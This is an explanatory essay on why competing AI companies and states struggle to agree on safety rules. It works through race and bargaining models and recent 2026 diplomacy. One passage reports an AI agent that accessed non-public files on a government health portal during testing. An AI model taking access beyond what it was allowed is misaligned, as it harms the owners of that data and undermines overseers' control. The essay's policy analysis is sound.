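# Why rival states and companies struggle to agree on AI safety, and what public pressure can change

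## The parties, the risk they share and what they could agree on

In an AI safety agreement, companies or governments that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence accept common rules to reduce a danger they all face. The core is usually a safety standard, which is a rule on how developers build, test or release AI that takes them time or money to follow and lowers the risk to everyone. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) described companies that would each prefer to release safe systems but believe they can't risk doing so, because a competitor might reach the market first. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several competing companies voiced support, but very few binding rules or commitments have followed.

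### Who competes, and for what

Rivals compete at three levels. Researchers compete for posts and for priority (being first with a result), and one who holds work back for safety's sake may lose both to a colleague. In 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in favour of "pacing" AI, or slowing the growth of its capabilities so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. It makes sense that they turned to a government, since a single researcher can't slow the field by working more slowly.

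Companies compete for customers and capital. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic prepared to list on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion, and that its prospectus named cyberattacks, biological weapons and the escape of powerful systems from human control among the risks. Frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models) will presumably find it harder to tell shareholders that they plan to wait when they have just sold them shares on the prospect of growth.

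States compete for power. In November 2026, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Within about a week of the new restrictions, President Trump had met President Xi in Shenzhen, on 19 November, and the two leaders had promised each other more cooperation on AI, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

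The levels also affect one another. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that OpenAI has argued against some regulations, such as those on the use of copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

### A shared risk of disputed size

The parties share several risks. They could lose control of an AI system that pursues goals nobody intended. Someone could misuse AI to help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. An accident in one country could also do damage in another. The Biometric Update article *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a small example from 2026, when an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) got into non-public files on an Australian government health portal during testing. These risks are shared because the harm can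 spread beyond whoever caused it, so a company that tests carefully can still suffer from a competitor's carelessness.

Researchers disagree about how big the risk is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The rest, about half or more, did not put the chance that high.

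Politicians are no less divided. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", while the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, saw an "enormous risk" in the lack of global rules (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that rich and poor countries perceive the risks of AI quite differently.

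Sometimes leaders of the same company disagree. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Yet The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* lists the head of Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed.

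### What an agreement could contain

Possible agreements range from very weak to very strong. Stronger ones require each party to give up more and usually need more checking, though the two do not increase in exact proportion.

One of the weakest agreements rivals could make is to exchange information. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the US and China to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each party gives up a little secrecy, because its testing methods offer clues to what its models can do. The others need to check almost nothing. If they learn nothing useful, they are little worse off, unless false reassurance makes them careless.

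Incident reporting is more demanding, because a party has to admit its failures to a competitor. Experts told VOA after a Trump–Xi summit in September that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold, perhaps an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country, or an accident that shuts down a hospital. They would also need technical staff to run the channel and a way to protect sensitive details. Each side must be able to tell whether the other has hidden an incident, but it will find this hard unless the damage reaches its own networks.

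If the parties agree to common tests before release, a developer must wait the weeks that the tests take and cannot release a model that fails. Others must be able to confirm that the developer ran the tests properly and released the same model it tested. But a standard that applies only at release would have come too late for the 2026 incidents that Biometric Update lists, which all took place during testing, before the systems reached any customer.

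Parties can also forbid particular uses of AI without restricting its development. The oldest case, autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, is discouraging. Countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing themselves to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). One campaigner counted it as the fourteenth year of talks. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but no written statement from their meeting contains this. An army that accepts such a limit gives up speed, which is much of what it wanted from AI. Compliance is also hard to check, because a drone that waits for a human order and one that does not may differ only in their software.

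Limits on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models) or on capability directly restrict the competition, because the leader gives up the chance to extend its lead and the follower gives up the chance to catch up. A limit on compute may be easier to check than a ban on a use, because inspectors can find and count large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this, but they concede that better algorithms could let developers build powerful systems in ways that are harder to monitor. To check a cap on capability, inspectors would have to examine the models themselves, including unreleased ones. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are fairly confident that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development.

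The strongest agreement is a pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Parties to a pause give up the benefits of continuing, including medical and economic ones. Each must be able to rule out a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance by one party while the others keep to the agreement. They also have to agree on when the pause ends, and they could easily disagree about whether a condition like "broad scientific consensus" has been met.

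At the start of December 2026 the parties had not got past the weak end of this range, and no binding international limit on frontier development existed. In the United States the White House and some of the leading companies had released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. The United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for alerts about incidents. Their November summit brought no major breakthrough, and Trump used the occasion to reject "any form of globalist regulation". California and the European Union impose binding duties on AI developers, but these are rules for companies doing business in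 each jurisdiction, not commitments between the United States and China. The UN General Assembly had an informal meeting on AI planned for 15 December, to prepare a global dialogue in May 2027.

### Two games that look alike

Why rivals stay with weak agreements depends partly on what each would do if it could count on the other to cooperate. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models for this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the other does, but defects if it doubts the other will. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In AI, defecting means racing, or competing to be first at the expense of safety.

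Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs for both games. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| What the two sides do | Payoff to side A in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to side A in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. In the stag hunt, A does better by holding back if B holds back (5 against 3) and by racing if B races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by leaving it. But a mutual race is stable too, and mistrust alone can cause it.

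In a stag hunt, the parties need assurance. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that something constrains the other as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence doesn't help, because a side that is certain of its rival's restraint gets a payoff of 4 by racing. The payoffs themselves have to change, for example through sanctions heavy enough to make racing the worse choice.

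*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that states face a prisoner's dilemma. If a state's security depends on its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, a state that pauses alone is worse off immediately, while the danger from a badly controlled system still lies in the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same dilemma but revise its payoffs. They first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it could cause catastrophes. Racing is still the better choice, since it yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The incentives change only when they also cut the payoff of racing alone to 3, since a narrow lead may not let the winner dominate others, and raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. A state then does better by holding back if its rival does too.

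So what a lone racer would win matters more than how bad a mutual race would be. The numbers are two authors' judgement, and a government that expects the winner to dominate will set the payoff for racing alone back to 4.

The answer may also depend on what the deal covers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels prove nothing by themselves, but they are plausible. A company probably loses little by reporting incidents if its competitors report theirs, while a state might gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on compute.

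Neither model applies if both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. This game is called a "deadlock", and it offers no mutually better deal to miss. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how this preference depends on beliefs about risk. Two players who always choose the safe option can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68, multiplied by the chance that no disaster wipes them out. Both therefore do better by racing unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. A government that sees AI as almost completely good may well believe the risk is lower than that.

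### Range, commitment and verification

The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to having no deal. Suppose two companies are negotiating over a testing period before each release. One would accept at most eight weeks and the other no less than four, so their bargaining range is four to eight weeks. If the second company insisted on at least ten, the range would be empty, and they could not reach a deal however well they negotiated.

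A commitment problem arises when a deal that all parties prefer fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose six weeks would suit both companies. A year after they agree, one of them might have a model ready that would win over the other's customers if it came out immediately. Both can foresee this when they negotiate, and it may stop them from signing.

Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. It helps with the commitment problem because a company that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating, but it only provides information. Penalizing violations is a separate task, called enforcement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing AI agreements beyond severe economic sanctions. Verification also creates a risk, because inspectors who can tell whether a developer is keeping to a limit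 may also learn how its models work, which would be valuable information for a rival.

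## How a race lowers the safety that every competitor wants

Rivals can end up taking more risk than any of them wants, even if no one has made or broken a promise. A competitor that puts more effort into speed has less left for safety. Most of the gain goes to whoever finishes first, but a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem since 2013. They largely agree on how the mechanism works but differ a good deal on how hard it is to escape.

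### Private gain and shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons a company has to hurry. Gan models three evenly matched companies, each deciding how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A company that finishes a month earlier collects its profits a month sooner, which Gan counts as a gain of 0.25 per cent. It also becomes more likely to win the main commercial prize at the expense of the other two, which adds about 2.5 per cent and brings the total to 2.75 per cent. The extra speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies, but each counts only its own third of that loss. A company will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay saves the industry an expected loss of at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

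If the three companies decided together, they would count the whole loss. The prize would also no longer be a reason to hurry, since one of them would win it at any speed. Their only remaining reason would be the 0.25 per cent, so they would wait whenever a month's delay saved more than that. A racing company slows down only if the delay saves about 33 times as much.

Gan applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research speed, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. These figures don't measure how dangerous the real race is, because Gan took the 18 months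 and the 75 per cent from the scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose that speed.

These figures are more useful for comparing the incentives. If finishing early no longer improved a company's odds of winning the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent, even though each company still ignored the others' losses. If the companies still competed for the prize but each counted all the harm its own speed could do, the chance would be 33 per cent. The full race requires both incentives, because a company that ignores two thirds of the loss in effect gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed.

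### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

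A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so the more skilful team usually wins if μ is 10. If μ is very small, a little less testing can decide the race.

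Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, which is the difference between s (its own attempt) and s(1 − e) (a rival's). So it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because with probability 1/n it would have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. The gain and the loss balance at

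s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if that number is above 1. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for skill therefore all lower safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk.

Suppose each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. The same reasoning gives s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. A weak team will probably not win, and its carelessness only matters if it does, so it has little to lose by being careless.

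If every team knows how capable the others are, only the capability gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake by choosing s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it gives up, it gets s(1 − e), where e is how much worse a rival's safe win is for it than its own. The leader therefore has to lower s until overtaking is no better than giving up, which happens at s = Δ/e. When the two teams are almost level, Δ is close to zero and so is safety.

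The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand. Such a team has to choose one safety level for all situations, so cutting safety adds risk even in races it would have won comfortably. A team that knows its rival is right behind it can cut safety just when the cut would decide the race. The order of the other two cases varies. At lower enmity, as in the third row, two teams that know everything are safer than two that each know only their own strength, because a team that knows it is far behind gives up.

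More teams generally mean more danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and in a large field a weak team hardly ever wins. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

Even in this model, secrecy between rivals is not always safer, because the effect of disclosure depends on what they learn. A leader that finds its advantage is larger than e takes no risk at all, so the same disclosure can reduce risk-taking in a lopsided race and increase it in a close one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to this problem in 2024, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, with rivals who differ in capability and don't know everything about each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025),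 in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, list that study among those on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with the 2013 result more directly. In their model, two companies continuously adjust their speed and can respond to each other, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company's internal models stay hidden until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses only once, so it can use information to decide how much to skimp on safety but not to respond to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the position of frontier developers, who make such choices repeatedly and can test each other's released models, but not unreleased ones.

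Sharing research results is different from knowing how strong a rival is. Gan shows that if all companies immediately published every finding on capabilities, they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. Publication also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the calculation.

### More firms, and firms that race at a loss

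Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Each wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. When more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. Risk also rises with the number of companies in Gan's scenario, although there each new company brings its own compute. The risk of catastrophe in that scenario is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

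Companies may keep racing even when building AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of going well, which would be worth 100 to the company that builds it, and a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 500 for every company. A company certain to win would expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, or −20, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out expects −100, because it shares the risk of catastrophe with no chance of the gain. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects −60. Joining is therefore the better choice, at least if staying out would not make the world any safer.

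Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, each company would be better off if AGI never came, but they all race to build it anyway. Below that size, the companies still expect to gain from achieving AGI. This may be why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for common rules while they keep building it.

One company can sometimes slow the race by itself. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Merely announcing caution isn't enough, because it gives rivals no reason to slow down.

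How much the others slow down is less certain. In Gan's model, it depends on how large the prize is compared with the value each company keeps whether or not it wins. Starting from an even race, if one of two companies slows slightly, the other always slows a little too. With three companies, the others slow only if the prize is more than three times that value, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In Gan's example of a large slowdown, one of three companies almost stops its capability research, and the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three faced the same limit. A company that slows down alone therefore gives up most of its chance at the prize for a modest gain in safety.

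Regulation can reduce risk less than expected for similar reasons. Suppose a government requires each company to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety research instead of 5 per cent, but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's scenario, the companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, using capacity that would otherwise have served customers. The risk still falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the same safety requirement combined with a common speed limit would lower it to about 4 per cent. Without that limit, the added safety makes the companies willing to go faster, which offsets part of the benefit.

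A badly aimed rule can increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous if the number of companies is above the critical market size, but safer if the number is below it, because developers then have enough resources for safety work alongside capability work. Capping compute in a market with few companies could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda told the school that the best answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A government might still accept the greater danger in return for the delay if it expected to use the extra years well.

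### Two countries choosing whether to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND model the rivalry between states as a single choice. Each of two countries either holds back at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one holds back, its chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the catastrophes that haste may bring.

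They leave these quantities as letters, so take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25 as an example.

| What the two countries do | Expected payoff to country 1 if c = 10 | Expected payoff to country 1 if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| 1 accelerates, 2 holds back | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| 1 holds back, 2 accelerates | 30 | 10 |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 20 here. If the cost, c, is 10, the gain is larger and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, the gain is smaller and the game is a stag hunt.

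Even the threat of a very severe catastrophe does not remove the danger of a race. Once country 2 accelerates, country 1 loses c, the harm from the catastrophe, whatever it does, so c does not affect its decision. In both columns, it gains 20 by accelerating too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims more generally that even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because it appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out. But this is true only if a player's own restraint does not change the danger. If country 2 is holding back, country 1 can prevent the catastrophe by holding back as well, so the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal to its decision.

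In reality, the two countries would choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues therefore let them choose in every round until AGI arrives, with a payoff in each round before then. Suppose c is still 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 5. Both agree to hold back, and each will accelerate permanently if the other ever does.

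If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country that keeps the agreement can expect a total return of 96. A country that breaks it can expect 72.7, because many rounds of low returns will probably follow. If the chance is 80 per cent, a country can expect 61 from keeping the agreement and 67.1 from breaking it, because AGI will probably arrive before the other country can retaliate. With these numbers, the agreement fails once the chance of arrival passes about 52 per cent a round.

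Rivals who would cooperate over a longer period may stop if they believe AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues cite Han and co-authors (2021) on how competitors might reward, punish or sanction one another. Those methods should also weaken as AGI gets closer, because the winner may no longer need to care how its rivals respond.

Cooperation in the repeated game also depends on competitors gaining more from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration while the race goes on. They may not, because companies sell each new model and governments may value each advance for military reasons, so both could gain more by accelerating. If so, a longer race would make restraint harder.

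### Whether a race is unavoidable

Many people who follow AI believe no agreement could stop the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He thought arms control would be unstable in a close race. RAND's game supports his view when being first brings a large advantage and rushing does little harm. The game gives less support to the stronger claim that a race must happen whatever the parties believe.

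Fudenberg and Koh go further. In their model, companies that care only about profit may slow down without any government intervention. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of it. If that danger is low, both companies race. If it is intermediate, it is stable for both to race or for both to hold back, as in a stag hunt. If it is high enough, only holding back is stable, and the leader stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. The cancellation argument fails here because the leader's own pause keeps the danger down.

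Roussel and colleagues similarly argue that self-interest alone could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses takes no risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

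Take two evenly matched states in a contest where the winner takes everything, so that W is 1 and defeat is worth nothing. Suppose also that they are fairly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas then give two thresholds for C:

- Above about 1.6, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses. It must believe that a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it.
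- Above about 8.9, it does best to pause even if its rival races.

Below the first threshold, a race is the only stable outcome. Above the second, both states pause without needing any assurance. Between the two, they are in a stag hunt, where each state will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

A government that takes human extinction seriously would surely put C above 1.6, and quite possibly above 8.9. But it would also have to accept the estimate that racing carries a 15 per cent risk. If the risk were 5 per cent, the first threshold would rise to about 2.9. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also lowers them.

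Unequal rivals face a further problem. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause. If C is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the other state does. The laggard does best to race even if the leader pauses, because it otherwise has little chance of winning. The leader would therefore pause but still face the danger created by the laggard's racing.

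The pause in this model is also more attractive than most real ones would be. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe and no penalty for the delay. A real moratorium might postpone the benefits of superintelligence for decades, or forever. A government that wanted those benefits soon would need a higher C before it agreed to pause.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the new government institutes for AI safety. The trend has been less clear since then. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and he played down the danger in his remarks in Shenzhen. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns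 for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. Neither fact makes the algebra wrong, but the claim that a moratorium is getting closer depends on their interpretation of politics, not on the model.

One side's beliefs may also depend on the other's actions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a government that calls the race unavoidable and speeds up helps make it unavoidable.

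### Quantities that nobody has measured

All these models depend on how much speed a developer gains by cutting safety, which nobody has measured. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each added unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that accelerates is likelier to be first, but they acknowledge that it might not be. Haste could cause small accidents, which could turn the public against AI and stall the country that hurried. If cutting safety brought no lead, countries in their game would not be tempted to accelerate, and mutual restraint would be worthwhile without a treaty.

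The size of the winner's advantage is just as uncertain. A country that comes second might copy the winner's work cheaply or learn from its mistakes. In the example above, raising B from 20 to 70 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 20 to 7.5, which is less than the lower cost of 10. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even though neither side fears a catastrophe more than before. Promising the loser a share of the benefits may therefore calm a race more easily than persuading both sides that the danger is greater.

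Which remedy would work depends partly on how great the danger is. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, racing is still more dangerous than a common rule, but the difference shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest for the prize explains about 44 per cent of that difference on average, down from 65. Below a risk of roughly 12 per cent, the companies in the model would use at least half their compute for capability research even with no prize to win, just to collect their profits sooner.

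Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. Respondents weren't asked about a race at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous than the future they had in mind, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But if the real risk were that low, taking away the prize would not slow companies much, and only a rule that made them count one another's losses, or the public's, would give them a reason to wait.

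## Why rivals who would all gain may still not agree on terms

If a common safety rule would leave every competitor better off, it isn't obvious why they don't agree on one. Political scientists have long faced the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. They could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance to roughly the outcome the war would produce.

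In his example, two people can split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so it is worth $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost A c and B d, measured as shares of the prize. A prefers peace if its share is more than p − c, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than p + d. The width of the bargaining range between those limits equals the sum of the two costs, so a costlier fight leaves more room for a deal. By this reasoning, rivals in a race that could kill them all should find it very easy to settle.

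Fearon finds three reasons why rational sides might fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both. They may have private information about their strength or determination, and a reason to misstate it. They may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a deal. Or what they want may be impossible to divide, so that no compromise exists. He sets aside wars that leaders are willing to start because other people will suffer the consequences. That case matters for AI because a company's owners could collect most of the profit from a race while the public bears most of the risk. Two such companies might prefer the race to any deal.

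### Two rivals and a prize of 100

Suppose two rivals, A and B, want a prize worth 100. If they agree to develop it carefully, they have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing, so they have 95 to divide. If they race, each spends 5 on the effort. Racing is then worth

100 × (chance of winning) × (chance of no catastrophe) − 5,

and neither will accept less than that from an agreement.

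| What the rivals believe | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects to win half the time, and both put the risk of a race at 40% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A expects to win 80% of the time and B 40%, and both put the risk at 10% | 67 | 31 | 98 |
| A expects to win 80% of the time and B 40%, and both put the risk at 40% | 43 | 19 | 62 |
| A expects to win 80% of the time and B 40%, but A puts the risk at 10% and B at 40% | 67 | 19 | 86 |

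In the first row, both rivals would accept any split that gives each at least 25. In the second, they are too optimistic, since the chances of winning they give themselves add up to 120 per cent, and they also think racing is fairly safe. Together they demand 98 but have only 95 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both. In the third row, they are just as optimistic about winning, but both believe the race has a 40 per cent chance of destroying the prize. Together they demand 62, which leaves 33 to bargain over.

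So rivals can reach a deal without agreeing on who is stronger, as long as they agree that the race is dangerous enough. With this much optimism, a deal becomes possible once both put the risk at 12.5 per cent. If both felt certain of winning, they would have to put the risk at 47.5 per cent. The survey medians of 5 to 10 per cent that Gan cites, which don't assume a race at full speed, would be too low for a deal in either case. Public awareness could help if it changes what leaders believe about the danger.

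In the example, a catastrophe is no worse for either side than losing the race. If each side counted it as a loss of 100, the demands in the second row would fall to 57 and 21, a total of 78. The agreement, which still carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, would be worth 85, so a deal would be possible again.

In the last row, only B thinks the race is very dangerous, and it has to give A at least 67 of the 95. If A privately shares B's fear, it would settle for 43, but by pretending to be calm it can make B think it won't accept less than 67. Officials who play down the danger may well mean what they say, but a rival can't be sure. A party that wants its competitors to slow down is tempted to exaggerate the danger instead.

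### Why rivals can't simply compare notes

According to Fearon, two fully rational parties with the same information would estimate the same odds of winning. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't. They could resolve the difference by sharing what they know, but each may get better terms by seeming stronger or more determined than it is.

Japan and Russia went to war in 1904 partly because Japan couldn't safely prove how strong it was. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russia's weaknesses in the region, and Japan's leaders knew how much their untested army had improved. They couldn't use this knowledge to get better terms, because the Russians had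 no reason to believe a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win would have given the plan away. A developer with a strong unreleased model is in a similar position, because competitors will discount a mere claim to be ahead and an inspection could reveal the developer's methods.

Private information can lead even a careful negotiator to risk a race. Suppose both rivals put the risk at 40 per cent, and A makes B one final offer. B knows whether its own chance of winning is 40 or 80 per cent, but A doesn't. B would accept an offer of 19 if its chance were 40 per cent, but would insist on 43 if it were 80.

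- If A offers 43, B always accepts, and A keeps 52.
- If A offers 19, it keeps 76 when B is weak. When B is strong they race, which is worth only 7 to A.

A does better with the low offer if it thinks the chance that B is weak is above about 65 per cent. At 75 per cent, the low offer is worth about 59 to A, so A makes it and accepts a one-in-four chance of a race that both sides would rather avoid. B can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

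Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it requires a sacrifice that a weaker or less determined party would not want to make. States mobilise troops or make public threats that their leaders can't easily back down from, though such signals can themselves cause a war. An AI company gives its rivals better evidence that it fears a catastrophe by holding back a profitable model than by making a speech.

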